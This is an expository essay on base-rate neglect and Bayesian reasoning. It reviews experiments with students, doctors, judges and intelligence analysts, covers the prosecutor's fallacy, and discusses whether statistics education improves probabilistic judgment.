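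Bar-Hillel never asked people directly how relevant they found each fact, and she admitted that she had no theory of what makes something seem relevant. Her account would risk being circular if nobody had asked, but Lyon and Slovic had done so in a 1976 study that she cites. They asked people to choose among three reasoned statements about the cab problem. Half chose the one saying that only the witness mattered, even though another explained why both facts mattered.

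### Drawing the sketch yourself

A base rate of 30 engineers in 100 applies to Jack only if someone really picked his sketch at random. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, point out that the people whose jobs we try to guess in everyday life are rarely picked at random. A man at a dean's birthday party, for example, is not a random draw from the population. Jack was not a random draw either, because the experimenters had written his sketch to fit a stereotype. If people suspected this, ignoring the base rate may have been sensible.

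Gigerenzer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 97 students at the University of Constance. Half of them read the original assurance that the sketches were random. The others saw ten sheets of paper, each marked E or L in the stated proportions, watched the experimenter fold them and shake them in an urn, and drew one themselves. They did this with six urns. (Every sheet in an urn secretly carried the same sketch, so all the students judged the same six people.)

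Among students who read the assurance, average answers differed by 9.8 percentage points between those told of 30% engineers and those told of 70%. Among students who drew the sheets, the difference was 17.3 points. Bayes' rule gives a difference of about 28 points, so the first group showed roughly a third of it and the second nearly two thirds. For Dick, the difference was 1 point in the first group and 18 in the second. Disbelief or inattention about the sampling therefore explains part of the original result, but students who drew the sheets still gave the base rate too little weight.

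When asked how they had reached their answers, about 41% of students in each condition said they looked at the sketch first and turned to the base rate only if the sketch did not settle the matter. Among those who read the assurance, 26% reported using the sketch alone, compared with 14% of those who drew.

Gigerenzer and colleagues also found that the original experiment was not very sensitive to whether people used the base rate. If a sketch fits 95% of engineers and 3% of lawyers, the correct answer is 99% with 70 engineers in the pool and 93% with 30, so even a perfect reasoner's answers would barely differ. If the sketch fits 70% of engineers and 40% of lawyers, the correct answers are 80% and 43%. Strong stereotypes can therefore account for some of the small differences that Kahneman and Tversky found, though not for the identical answers about Dick.

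In a second experiment, the students judged football matches. They read how many of 34 games a team had won that season and the half-time score of one of those games, picked at random, and estimated the probability that the team had won it. Their answers were indistinguishable from what Bayes' rule allows. Football fans often revise their expectations at half-time, so this is a familiar kind of problem. It was also easier to give answers consistent with the rule here than in the cab problem, because the experiment didn't specify how strongly a half-time lead predicts a win, so several sets of answers would have fit.

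### Disputes over the correct answer

Koehler (1996) reviewed this literature in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* and concluded that psychologists had oversold the fallacy. He argued that people almost always use base rates to some extent, and that how much depends on the task. For example, people rely on base rates more when they have learned them from experience or when the base rates are more informative than the other evidence.

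Part of this disagreement is about words. Tversky and Kahneman used "neglect" to cover both ignoring a base rate and grossly underweighting it, so the 5-point difference between their two groups is neglect by their definition, while Koehler counts it as use of the base rate. The size of the effect is more informative than either label.

Koehler's other main objection was that the supposedly correct answer is often open to dispute, because researchers apply Bayes' rule without checking its assumptions or asking what people assume. In the cab problem, for example, the answer of 41% assumes that the city's mix of cabs also holds at the place and time of the accident. If half the cabs in the district where the accident happened were Blue, the answer would be 80%. Bar-Hillel herself thought it legitimate to replace the city's figure with the district's.

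This makes an answer of 80% weaker evidence of irrationality, but it does not explain why people give it. Almost everyone answered 15% when there was no witness, so they seem to have accepted the city's figure as a reasonable starting point. The objection also applies less to the engineer-lawyer experiment, where participants were told that the draw was random and comparing the groups did not require a single correct answer.

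Several commentaries appeared with Koehler's review. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996) called his critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended laboratory experiments and the use of Bayes' rule as a standard. *Nuancing should not imply neglecting* (1996) agreed that the results needed more careful interpretation but warned against treating them as explained away.

A separate doubt is that participants may have thought the experimenter wanted them to use the detailed sketches, since people usually mention things in conversation because they matter. Kahneman and Tversky told participants that a panel of experts had been highly accurate in judging the same sketches, and promised a bonus for getting close to the experts' answers. Anyone who believed this had reason to think the sketches were informative.

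A 1991 experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, cited in *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* (Ferreira, Assunção and Seruti, 2023), supports this explanation. People relied more on the sketch when they thought a psychologist, rather than a computer, had written it. Conversational cues do less to explain the cab problem, where people also neglect the base rate even though the text presents both facts in the same neutral way.

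### Bias and noise in Lisbon

Later researchers often made the base rates in the engineer-lawyer problem more extreme. In the version in *When Type 2 Processing Misfires*, the group has 5 engineers and 995 lawyers, and participants judge only which profession is more likely. A sketch would have to fit engineers 199 times as often as lawyers to make the two professions equally likely. Participants' choices show whether they favored the sketch or the base rate, but not whether they can combine the two.

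Ferreira and colleagues tested this with 80 students at the University of Lisbon. Before each problem, the students estimated what percentages of engineers and lawyers would fit the description. The researchers then chose a base rate for each student that made the correct answer 25%, 50% or 75%. For example, a student might think that 90% of engineers and 30% of lawyers enjoy science fiction and writing code. With 10 engineers and 90 lawyers in the pool, 9 engineers and 27 lawyers would fit, so the chance that a person who fits is an engineer is 25%.

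The last column of the table shows the answer that student would give by averaging the base rate with the 75% that the description alone would suggest.

| Correct answer | Median answer | Mean answer | Answer by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 42.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 47% | 50% |
| 75% | 60% | 56% | 62.5% |

The students clearly used the base rates. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the students averaged the two sources, as Bar-Hillel's participants had done with two witnesses, instead of multiplying odds. Averaging fits the second and third rows well but the first less well.

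The procedure may have helped, because it reminded students of their own estimates and changed the base rate from one problem to the next. Earlier research had found that people pay more attention to base rates that vary, although Gigerenzer and colleagues mention a test with engineers and lawyers in which varying them made practically no difference.

The median answers were good, but individual errors were large. On average, answers were 20 percentage points away from the correct one, but some were too high and others too low, so the errors nearly cancelled out and the average answer was only 4.5 points too low. Ferreira and colleagues use "systematic bias" for the overall tendency in one direction and "noise" for the scatter. They compared both with scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong.

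Students with the highest scores were off by 17 points on average, and those with the lowest by 23. The lowest scorers' errors almost cancelled out, but the highest scorers' answers were on average 12 points too low. Ferreira and colleagues interpret this as a small but consistent underweighting of base rates among more reflective people. That is hard to reconcile with their own example. A student who ignored the base rates would answer 75% every time, which is 50 points too high in the first case, 25 points too high in the second and correct in the third. Ignoring base rates would therefore make answers too high on average, so something else must have pulled the reflective students' answers down, perhaps a reluctance to give high probabilities.

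## From 1978: doctors, lawyers and other practitioners

The participants in the cab and engineer problems were mostly students, and little in their daily lives depended on such judgments. Doctors regularly interpret test results, and most came across the terms sensitivity and specificity in medical school. If instruction or experience taught people to use base rates, doctors should do better than students, and senior doctors should do better than junior ones.

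### One question, asked three times

In 1978, Ward Casscells, Arno Schoenberger and Thomas Graboys reported how 60 people at Harvard Medical School's teaching hospitals answered one question. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%. How likely is a person with a positive result to have the disease, if nothing is known about their symptoms? Among 1,000 people, one has the disease and about 50 others test positive, so the answer is 1 in 51, or about 2%. Eleven of the 60 (18%) got this right. The most common answer, from 27 people, was 95%.

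Arjun Manrai and colleagues repeated the question at a Boston hospital and published the results in 2014. *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (Greenspun, 2015) quotes their main finding, that 14 of 61 people answered correctly and 27 again said 95%. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* gives the results by rank, so the two surveys can be compared. Attending physicians are fully qualified doctors in charge of patients' care.

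| Correct answers | 1978 | 2014 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 4 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Residents and other staff | 3 of 20 | 6 of 26 | 20% |
| Attending physicians | 4 of 20 | 6 of 25 | 22% |

These samples are small, but they show no sign that years on the wards helped.

The question has two flaws. It leaves out the hit rate, so readers have to assume that the test never misses a case. It is also ambiguous, because someone could take "a false-positive rate of 5%" to mean that 5% of positive results are false, which would make 95% the right answer.

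In a larger survey, *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) put a clearer version of the question to 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care. This version stated that the test had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. The median answer was still 95%, so the ambiguous phrase cannot be the main cause of the error.

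Morgan and colleagues also asked how likely a person with a negative result was to have the disease. The correct answer is 0%, because a test with 100% sensitivity never misses a case, but the median answer was 5%. Ignoring the base rate doesn't by itself explain this error, since the answer is 0% at any base rate. Many practitioners apparently treated the test as "95% accurate" for both positive and negative results, without considering what the 95% was a percentage of.

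### Mammograms, textbooks and HIV tests

The mammography problem comes from the American physician David Eddy, whose *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (1982) examined how doctors use a mammogram to decide whether a woman with a breast mass needs a biopsy. Eddy put the problem to an informal sample of physicians. As Gigerenzer recalls in an article for the Association for Psychological Science, about 95 out of 100 answered around 75%, when the correct figure is below 8%. Those who got it wrong usually told Eddy they had assumed that the chance of cancer given a positive X-ray was about the same as the chance of a positive X-ray given cancer, which is the inverse fallacy.

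Eddy found the same confusion in print. One journal article noted that mammograms show no sign of cancer in about one in five women who have it. Its author concluded that a doctor who postpones a biopsy after a negative mammogram runs a one-in-five risk of leaving a cancer in place. But one in five is the chance of a negative result given cancer, not the chance of cancer given a negative result. With the numbers in the standard problem, the chance of cancer after a negative result is about 0.2%. Even if a fifth of women with such a mass had cancer, it would be only about 5%. Some doctors may have learned the error from their professional reading.

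In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998), Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf problems about four diagnostic tests. The physicians were right about 10% of the time when the information was given as probabilities, and did much better when it was given as counts. According to a UC San Diego course handout, 24 German doctors disagreed widely about a mammography problem whose correct answer is 9%. Eight of them said 90%, eight gave figures from 50% to 80%, and eight said 10% or less.

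In *What are natural frequencies?*, Gigerenzer (2011) describes giving a similar problem to 160 gynaecologists, who deal with mammograms more often than most doctors, at the start of a training session. The correct answer was again about 9%. Only 21% chose it, slightly fewer than the 25% expected from random guessing among the four options. Most (60%) said 80% to 90%, and 19% said 1%, which was the base rate. Answering 1% is the reverse of base-rate neglect, because it treats a positive mammogram as no evidence.

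All of these doctors answered questions on paper. In a 1998 study, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Axel Ebert looked at what professionals tell actual clients. One of them visited 20 German public health centres as a client, presenting himself as a heterosexual man at low risk, and took an HIV test at each. Suppose 1 in 10,000 such men has the virus, the test almost never misses it, and 1 in 10,000 uninfected men gets a false positive. Among 10,000 men there will then be about one true positive and one false one, so a positive result means a 50% chance of infection. Half of the counsellors, whose job was to explain this test, told him that a positive result would make it 100% certain that he was infected, and most said that false positives do not happen.

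### Where the estimate starts

Practitioners have to estimate the base rate for a real patient themselves, as they did in the main part of Morgan and colleagues' survey. They read descriptions of four patients and estimated how likely the disease was before any test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel worked out the correct ranges, shown here in brackets, from published research.

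| Disease | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Blocked blood flow to the heart | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

Every median is too high, including those from before the test. To separate the starting estimate from the revision, Morgan and colleagues divided each person's odds after the test by their odds before it. This gives the likelihood ratio that the person in effect applied. For a positive mammogram, the median ratio was 44, while the research supports a value between 13 and 33. Most of the error, however, came from the starting estimate, which was about 20 times too high. A practitioner who started at the correct 0.25% and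 multiplied the odds by 44 would have reached 10% instead of 50%.

A positive exercise stress test should a little more than double the odds of heart disease, but practitioners multiplied them by 21. Negative mammograms had almost no effect on their estimates. The median ratio of the odds after the test to the odds before it was 1, meaning no change, although a negative result should cut the odds of cancer by at least three quarters.

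The practitioners were not given a base rate and had to rely on their own knowledge, which was inaccurate, so their high starting estimates are not base-rate neglect in the sense used so far. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* says that doctors learn over the years how common diseases are in their own clinics and use this intuitively when they read a test. Morgan and colleagues' results offer little support for that. The residents had practiced for a median of 1.5 years, and everyone else, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants, for a median of 11. The attending physicians' starting estimate was somewhat better than the residents' for breast cancer (2% against 5%) and slightly worse for pneumonia (85% against 80%).

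Part of the gap may have causes other than poor reasoning. Many of the practitioners worked in academic hospitals, where patients are sicker than average, which may have raised their estimates. The man in the urinary scenario had no pain or difficulty urinating, and current guidelines don't classify bacteria without symptoms as an infection, so some practitioners may have disagreed with the panel about the definition of infection rather than its probability. Neither point explains an estimate of 50% for breast cancer in a woman with no symptoms or risk factors.

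Lack of instruction is not an obvious explanation either. Morgan said in Healio's *Primary care providers overestimate likelihood of disease before, after certain tests* (2021) that medical schools teach the subject "as math equations and 2x2 tables", but that this does not carry over to patient care. A brief from AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, similarly says that students may learn about test accuracy, but rarely as part of working with patients.

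### Senior doctors and confident mistakes

In November 2026, in the most recent test of the effect of experience, Hefter and colleagues compared 30 physicians from two German hospitals with 56 undergraduates in psychology and medicine. Everyone answered eight problems in percentages, about conditions such as prostate cancer, malaria and HIV, and rated their certainty in each answer from 0 to 4.

Hefter and colleagues wanted to distinguish people who firmly believe something false from people who are only guessing. They counted a correct answer as +1 and a wrong one as −1, multiplied this by the certainty rating and averaged the results. An answer given with complete certainty scores +4 if correct and −4 if wrong, while a wrong guess scores 0.

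| | Number of people | Average score | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56 | −0.83 | 17% |
| All physicians | 30 | −0.55 | 23% |
| Residents | 11 | −1.24 | 13% |
| Specialists and senior physicians | 19 | −0.15 | 29% |

The difference between physicians and students was not statistically significant. Many of the students were in psychology, a subject with a good deal of statistics, so they were a stronger comparison group than ordinary laypeople. The difference between senior doctors and residents was significant. A score of this kind can rise just because people become less sure of their wrong answers, but the senior doctors also got more answers right, as shown in the last column, which is calculated from the error rates on each problem.

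This is the only comparison by rank that clearly favours experience, and it depends on 11 residents. The effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to very large. Hefter and colleagues call the finding preliminary and mention another explanation, that doctors with stronger analytical skills are more likely to reach senior posts. Weighed against the table from Harvard and Boston and Morgan and colleagues' survey of 492 doctors, the finding justifies little more than a larger study.

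### The prosecutor's fallacy

Courts face the same problem when an expert reports that a suspect matches a trace from a crime scene. Suppose the trace must have come from someone in a region of 500,000 people, and 1 in 100,000 people would match it by chance. The prosecutor tells the jury there is only a 1 in 100,000 chance that the defendant is innocent.

That figure is the probability that the defendant would match if he were not the source, but the jury needs the probability that he is not the source given that he matches. About five people in the region would match by chance, and the true source matches too. If the police found the defendant by searching a database and have no other evidence, he is one of about six people who match, so the chance that he left the trace is about 17%. Confusing the two probabilities is called the prosecutor's fallacy, a legal version of the inverse fallacy.

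William Thompson and Edward Schumann named the prosecutor's fallacy in 1987, along with its counterpart, the defence attorney's fallacy. A defence lawyer commits the second by arguing that a match is nearly worthless because five other people would also match. But the match has raised the odds from 1:500,000 to 1:5. If other evidence had already put the chance at 10%, the same match would raise it above 99.9%. When Thompson and Schumann showed students a fallacious argument for each side, most missed the flaw in at least one.

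Perhaps the best-known real case is that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor convicted in 1999 of murdering her two infant sons. A paediatrician testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He had squared the figure for one death, 1 in 8,543, which is correct only if the deaths are independent. Brothers share genes and a home, so their deaths may not be. Even a correct figure would not have been the probability that she was innocent, because two murders by a mother are also extremely rare and the jury had to weigh one rare explanation against the other. The Court of Appeal quashed her convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed laboratory results.

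Some judges neglect base rates too. In 2001, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich reported giving a problem to about 160 US federal magistrate judges. A barrel breaks loose at a warehouse and injures a passer-by. Workers secure barrels carelessly 1 time in 1,000. A carelessly secured barrel breaks loose 90% of the time and a properly secured one 1% of the time. Carelessness therefore accounts for 0.9 of every 10.9 accidents, or 8%. About 41% of the judges correctly chose the lowest of four ranges, 0% to 25%, and about 40% chose the highest. This is better than guessing and better than most of the medical results, though choosing a range is easier than producing a number. American judges can look up Bayes' rule in the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which includes a section on its use in medical reasoning.

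Samuel Lindsey, Ralph Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave German law students and young legal professionals the files of criminal cases with DNA evidence. When the files stated the evidence as probabilities, about one in eight professionals and almost none of the students correctly worked out how likely the defendant was to be the source of the trace. Those who read the same evidence as counts were also less inclined to convict, so misreading the probabilities can affect a verdict.

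### When practice can teach

People cannot learn from practice what they never see in their work. Of the 1,000 women in the mammography problem, a cancer surgeon meets the 10 who have cancer, 8 of whom had a positive mammogram. Over years of such cases, the surgeon learns the hit rate, 80%. A doctor who follows up all 103 women with positive results sees 8 cancers and 95 false alarms, and learns the posterior without doing any arithmetic. A doctor who hears back only about the women who turn out to be ill learns neither figure.

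Only 2 of the 897 women with negative results have cancer. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much more likely cancer is after a positive result than after a negative one. If cancer were equally common in both groups, the test would be useless, but a doctor who saw only the positive results couldn't know that.

Practitioners also need to see outcomes soon enough and often enough to correct their judgments. At a rate of 0.25%, a doctor who sees 200 women a year like the one in Morgan and colleagues' scenario will meet one with breast cancer about every two years. Treatment can also make outcomes misleading. In that survey, 99.6% of practitioners would prescribe antibiotics after a positive chest X-ray. If the patient recovers, the doctor may take this as proof of pneumonia, although a patient with a viral infection would probably have recovered anyway. Judges and jurors get even less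 feedback, because nobody tells them afterwards whether the defendant committed the crime.

Weather forecasters have nearly ideal conditions for learning to estimate probabilities. They state a probability of rain every day, find out the next day whether they were right, and see the dry days as well as the wet ones. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler compared American forecasters' stated chances of rain with the weather that followed and found close agreement. When forecasters said 70%, it rained about 70% of the time. Doctors' estimates were much less accurate in a study that Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead published in 1981. The doctors estimated the chance of pneumonia in more than 1,500 patients with a cough. Of the patients they gave a nearly 90% chance, only about one in five had pneumonia.

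But people who forecast accurately can still get word problems wrong. In 2014, Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who get feedback more slowly than weather forecasters do. The analysts distinguished well between events that happened and events that didn't, and if anything they were too cautious, like the students who watched chips being drawn from bags. When Mandel gave 43 intelligence analysts Bayesian word problems, their answers broke the rules of probability often enough that a brief lesson clearly improved them.

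Doctors may handle patients more sensibly than their answers on paper suggest. *Pretest expectations strongly influence interpretation of abnormal laboratory results and further management* followed 87 primary care physicians and the patients for whom they ordered laboratory tests. Before seeing the results, the doctors recorded how likely they thought disease was, and they considered it unlikely in 43% of patients. The average patient had about ten tests, and 64% of patients had at least one abnormal result. If ten independent tests each give an abnormal result in 5% of healthy people, about 40% of healthy people will have at least one. A doctor therefore needs to discount an abnormal result in someone who seemed well. These doctors' prior expectations strongly affected how they read abnormal results, so they were using base rates, although this doesn't establish that they gave them the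 right weight.

Hefter and colleagues caution that problems like theirs greatly simplify real diagnosis, and that scores on them do not measure a doctor's overall diagnostic skill. One of the practitioners Morgan and colleagues surveyed said that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine". There is some sense in this, because doctors can often choose the right action even when their estimate is wrong. If antibiotics are worth giving whenever the chance of pneumonia exceeds 30%, a doctor who says 95% and one who correctly says 55% will both prescribe them. The error matters when the estimate and the true probability fall on opposite sides of the treatment threshold. After a positive stress test, 78% of the practitioners would treat a patient for heart disease when the real chance was at most 11%.

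It also matters when the patient decides and has only the doctor's figure to go on. WGBH's *Doctors' muddled statistical knowledge may harm patients* (2015) describes the New England Center for Investigative Reporting's investigation into prenatal screening. The center found that companies oversold the accuracy of their tests, and that some women, poorly advised by their doctors, had aborted healthy fetuses after false positives.

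## From 1986: what a statistics course or a degree changes

Medical schools teach students about the accuracy of tests, yet the doctors in the surveys did little better than students. Perhaps statistics lessons seldom change how people think outside the classroom. For most of the twentieth century, psychologists would have expected this. They had rejected an older belief, going back to Plato, that training in arithmetic, logic or Latin improves reasoning in general. Early in the century, Edward Thorndike had found that practice at one task, such as estimating the areas of rectangles, barely improved performance on slightly different tasks. In the 1980s, the psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues at the University of Michigan reopened the question, using statistics as their main test case.

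### Twenty-five minutes on sample size

The law of large numbers implies that a large random sample usually resembles its population more closely than a small one does. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, tested whether a short lesson on this rule would change how people explain everyday events. They paid 347 adults and high school students from suburban New Jersey to take part, and randomly assigned each small group to a training condition. Some people read four pages about sampling and watched the experimenter draw gumballs from a glass urn, first one at a time, then 4, then 25. Others read three worked examples, and a third set had both kinds of training. The rest read a one-sentence definition of the rule or had no training.

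Everyone then wrote answers to 15 problems that the rule could help with. In one, a man called Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes and decides that an old man, who has played them for years, is wrong about which one pays better. The researchers counted an answer as statistical if it mentioned chance, variation or sample size. They counted it as good if it also used the idea correctly, for example by noting that the old man had seen far more plays than Keith.

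| Training | Statistical answers | Share of those that were good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% |
| Urn lesson | 56% | 67% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Both | 64% | 71% |

Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all answers that were both statistical and good, which rose from 23% with no training to 46% with both kinds of training. The definition alone made no significant difference, so the training did more than remind people of the rule.

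The worked examples all dealt with things people can measure, such as sports results, but they helped just as much with problems about lotteries and matters of taste, such as which college a student would enjoy. A second experiment, with 166 Michigan undergraduates, also found no sign that people improved most on the kind of problem they had practised. Fong and colleagues concluded that people had learned an abstract rule, but some overused it. On three problems where the sample was already large enough, about 16% of trained people complained that it was too small, compared with 10% of untrained people.

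Neilens's *Training and Dual Processes in Human Thinking* (2005) reports two more training studies with the same rule. Her training also led to more analytic answers on everyday problems, but it eliminated bias only in people's written justifications. The Michigan team had scored written explanations, so their results may overstate how much people's judgments changed.

### A telephone survey about sport

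People in these experiments answered the problems straight after the lesson, in the same room. To see whether a real course had any effect outside the classroom, Fong and colleagues phoned 193 men enrolled in an introductory statistics course at Michigan. They called a random half in the first week of term and the other half in the last week. The caller claimed to be surveying students' opinions on sport, and nobody voiced any suspicion.

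One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A statistical answer is that a player who wins the award has probably had an exceptionally good year, even by his own standards. The share of students who gave this kind of answer rose from 16% in the first week of the course to 37% in the last. Another question was why the best batting average after two weeks is about .450 when no player has ever kept that up for a whole season. Statistical answers rose from 50% to 70%. The course made no difference on the other two questions, about tie-breakers in squash and a study of married athletes, and the researchers could not explain why.

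The rookie question is about regression to the mean, the tendency for an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Another of the team's questions shows how closely this is related to Bayes' rule. A businesswoman who has a superb first meal at a restaurant usually finds the second one disappointing. Suppose 10% of restaurants serve a superb meal 90% of the time, and the rest do so 30% of the time. In 100 first visits, she will have 9 superb meals at the best restaurants and 27 at the others. After one superb meal, the chance that she has found one of the best restaurants is 9 out of 36, or 25%, and the chance that her next meal there will be superb is 45%. If she confidently expects another superb meal, she is neglecting the base rate, which is the low proportion of restaurants that are among the best.

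But the question gave no such figures and did not ask for a probability. People only had to see that one good meal might have been luck. Just 5% of undergraduates with no college statistics did, compared with 80% of the staff at a research laboratory, nearly all of whom had doctorates and had taken several statistics courses. In another version, the diner could not read the menu and ordered by dropping a pencil on it. With this hint that chance was involved, half of the untrained undergraduates gave a statistical answer.

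Fong and colleagues deliberately chose easy problems. They left out the kind that almost nobody solves without training, citing some of Kahneman and Tversky's as examples. They warned that a brief lesson may help only with problems that some untrained people already get right. The mammography problem, when stated in percentages, is much harder than those problems.

### Two years of graduate school

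Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett studied students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at Michigan for *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988). They compared first-year students with third-year students and retested the first-year students two years later. In a separate check, 129 medical students took the test twice, six weeks apart, and their scores did not rise.

The test had four parts:

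- The statistical questions were about sample size and regression to the mean, and included the one about batting averages.
- The methodological questions were about fair comparisons. In one, a mayor credits his police chief with a 12% fall in crime, and the best reply is that crime fell by 18% in the two most similar cities nearby.
- The "conditional reasoning" questions were about if-then logic. In one, an airport official has to check that everyone entering the country has had a cholera vaccination. Each traveller's form shows "entering" or "in transit" on one side and a list of vaccinations on the other. The official needs to turn over a form that reads "entering" and one whose list lacks cholera, but no others.
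- The verbal questions served as a comparison, because the researchers expected every group to improve on them slightly.

The first two parts produced such similar results that the researchers combined them. The airport problem involves no probabilities, so improvement on that part is not evidence of better Bayesian reasoning.

The researchers reported the Michigan gains as charts and significance tests. The figures below, calculated from those tests, are the average gain of the students tested twice, divided by the standard deviation of their individual gains.

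| Field | Students tested twice | Statistics and method | If-then logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 24 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| Medicine | 87 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Law | 77 | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.33 |
| Chemistry | 18 | Not significant | Not significant |

If the gains followed a bell curve, about 86% of the psychology students improved at statistics and method, compared with about 63% of the medical students and 55% of the law students. Lehman and colleagues described the effects of both psychology and medicine as large, but on this measure medicine is closer to law than to psychology. In his later chapter of *Education and a Civil Society* (Callan, Grotzer and colleagues), Nisbett wrote that medical training improves such answers "somewhat".

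The researchers attribute these results to students learning the rules they need in their field. Psychology students constantly have to think about samples and comparison groups because people vary and their behaviour has many causes. Michigan's medical students received a pamphlet on statistics, read research articles, and heard about false positives and false negatives. Law students practise reasoning about permissions and obligations, which resemble the if-then problems. Chemistry students, at least in their early years, mostly deal with causes that reliably produce the same effect.

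A partial replication at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared first-year and third-year students. In the social branches of psychology, such as personality and clinical psychology, first-year students answered 41% of the questions on statistics and method correctly and third-year students answered 64%. In chemistry, the scores were 29% and 34%. In the more biological and experimental branches of psychology, third-year students did no better than first-year students, scoring 36% against 47%. Students in these branches learn the same statistical rules as those in the social branches, but Lehman and colleagues think they get less practice in applying them to everyday events. This explanation is plausible, but the sample from the biological and experimental branches had only 17 students across both years.

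In a similar study reported in 1990, Lehman and Nisbett followed undergraduates through four years of college, as Beins, Landrum and Posey (2011) note in a white paper on psychology education. Students in different fields started with similar scores. By their fourth year, those in psychology and the other social sciences had improved greatly at reasoning about statistics and research methods, while those in the natural sciences and humanities had improved at if-then logic. Students who took more mathematics courses tended to improve more at if-then logic, with a correlation of 0.31 across all fields and 0.66 within the natural sciences.

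By contrast, a full university course in logic did not improve students' answers to if-then problems in an experiment by Patricia Cheng and colleagues. Nisbett attributes this to teaching working best when it refines a rule people already half know. Most people have some sense that a single visit to a college could mislead them, but everyday life doesn't give them a similar sense of the less obvious rules of formal logic. If he is right, how well Bayes' rule can be taught depends on whether people already have a rough version of it. The bag experiments suggest that they do, since people revised their beliefs in the right direction, but answers of 80% to the mammography problem suggest otherwise.

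The Michigan studies cannot settle this, because few if any of their questions required a Bayesian update. Lehman and colleagues listed base rates among the principles behind their statistical questions, but none of the examples they describe gives a base rate and the accuracy of some evidence, then asks for a posterior. There is also reason for caution because, although psychology students improved the most, the psychology graduate students who judged Tom W. for Kahneman and Tversky largely ignored the sizes of the academic fields.

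### Degrees, universities and Bayesian problems

Most experiments on Bayesian reasoning have used students, so they reveal little about people with less schooling. For the four experiments in *Natural frequencies and Bayesian reasoning*, Siegrist and Keller (2011) drew random samples from the general population. About 40% of people could solve the problems when the story was not medical and the numbers were fairly easy. The less educated group gave substantially more correct answers when the researchers stated the problem in counts instead of probabilities. These people had taken no course between the two versions, so at least some of their errors came from how the problem was written. Even with counts, most people got the problems wrong.

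People were also twice as likely to solve a problem about a social situation as one about medicine. A lack of training in probability would not explain that difference, because the arithmetic does not depend on the subject.

In 2006, Gary Brase, Laurence Fiddick and Clare Harries reported that students at leading national universities did better on Bayesian problems than students at regional ones, and that paid students did better than unpaid students. The effect of pay suggests that some wrong answers come from lack of effort. Both differences make experiments harder to compare, because paid students at a selective university will probably do better on the same problem than unpaid students elsewhere.

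The difference between universities is not good evidence about teaching, because selective universities admit students who already have high grades and test scores. To show that the teaching mattered, researchers would have to test students when they arrive and again later.

Degrees in medicine and law do not seem to make people good at Bayesian reasoning. Büchter, Eichler and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train Novices in Bayesian Reasoning*, designed a course for students of both subjects because even experts in these fields struggle with it. Besides getting the right number, they wanted a doctor or lawyer to know how the answer changes if, say, the disease is rarer, and to be able to explain the result to someone else. A person who has memorised the formula for an exam may be unable to do either.

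### What schools teach

Recent school-leavers in Germany can't easily be described as people who have never studied probability. The students in the Regensburg experiment mentioned earlier all knew probability trees and two-by-two tables from school. In *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, Steib, Büchter and colleagues (2025) describe these as the usual classroom diagrams and note that teachers and textbooks usually fill them with probabilities instead of counts.

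For the mammography problem, a student would draw a tree with two branches, 1% for cancer and 99% for no cancer. Each branch splits again into positive and negative results. The probability of a positive result is 80% with cancer and 9.6% without it. Multiplying along the two paths that end in a positive result gives 0.8% and 9.5%, the same products as in Bayes' rule.

The answer does not appear on this tree. The student has to notice that both paths matter, add them, and divide the first by the total. But the 80% is on a branch joining "cancer" and "positive", so a student who looks for the answer on the diagram may well pick it.

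A two-by-two table puts true and false positives in the same column, which makes the last step easier to see. But its cells hold the products, 0.8% and 9.5%, which aren't given in the problem, so students must calculate them before they can fill in the table. Steib and colleagues report that both diagrams are of only limited help when they contain probabilities, and that counts make them much more useful. Familiarity with percentages can get in the way, because some students who are given counts convert them back to percentages.

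The Common Core standards, which most US states adopted from 2010, directly address the inverse fallacy. High school students are expected to compare the chance that a smoker has lung cancer with the chance that someone with lung cancer smokes, and to find conditional probabilities from two-way tables of counts. Most of the American practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' survey had left school by 2010, so their answers do not show whether this approach works. A standard also does not guarantee good lessons. Steib and colleagues observe that probability has become more prominent in curricula worldwide, but that textbooks and teaching do not always cover it well.

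### Who chooses to study statistics

Nisbett uses a problem about a weight-loss club to teach research methods. Of 138 people who joined, 81 were still attending after three months, and those 81 had lost an average of 9.7 pounds. This does not show that the club works, because people who were not losing weight may have left. Such self-selection also affects comparisons between people with different degrees.

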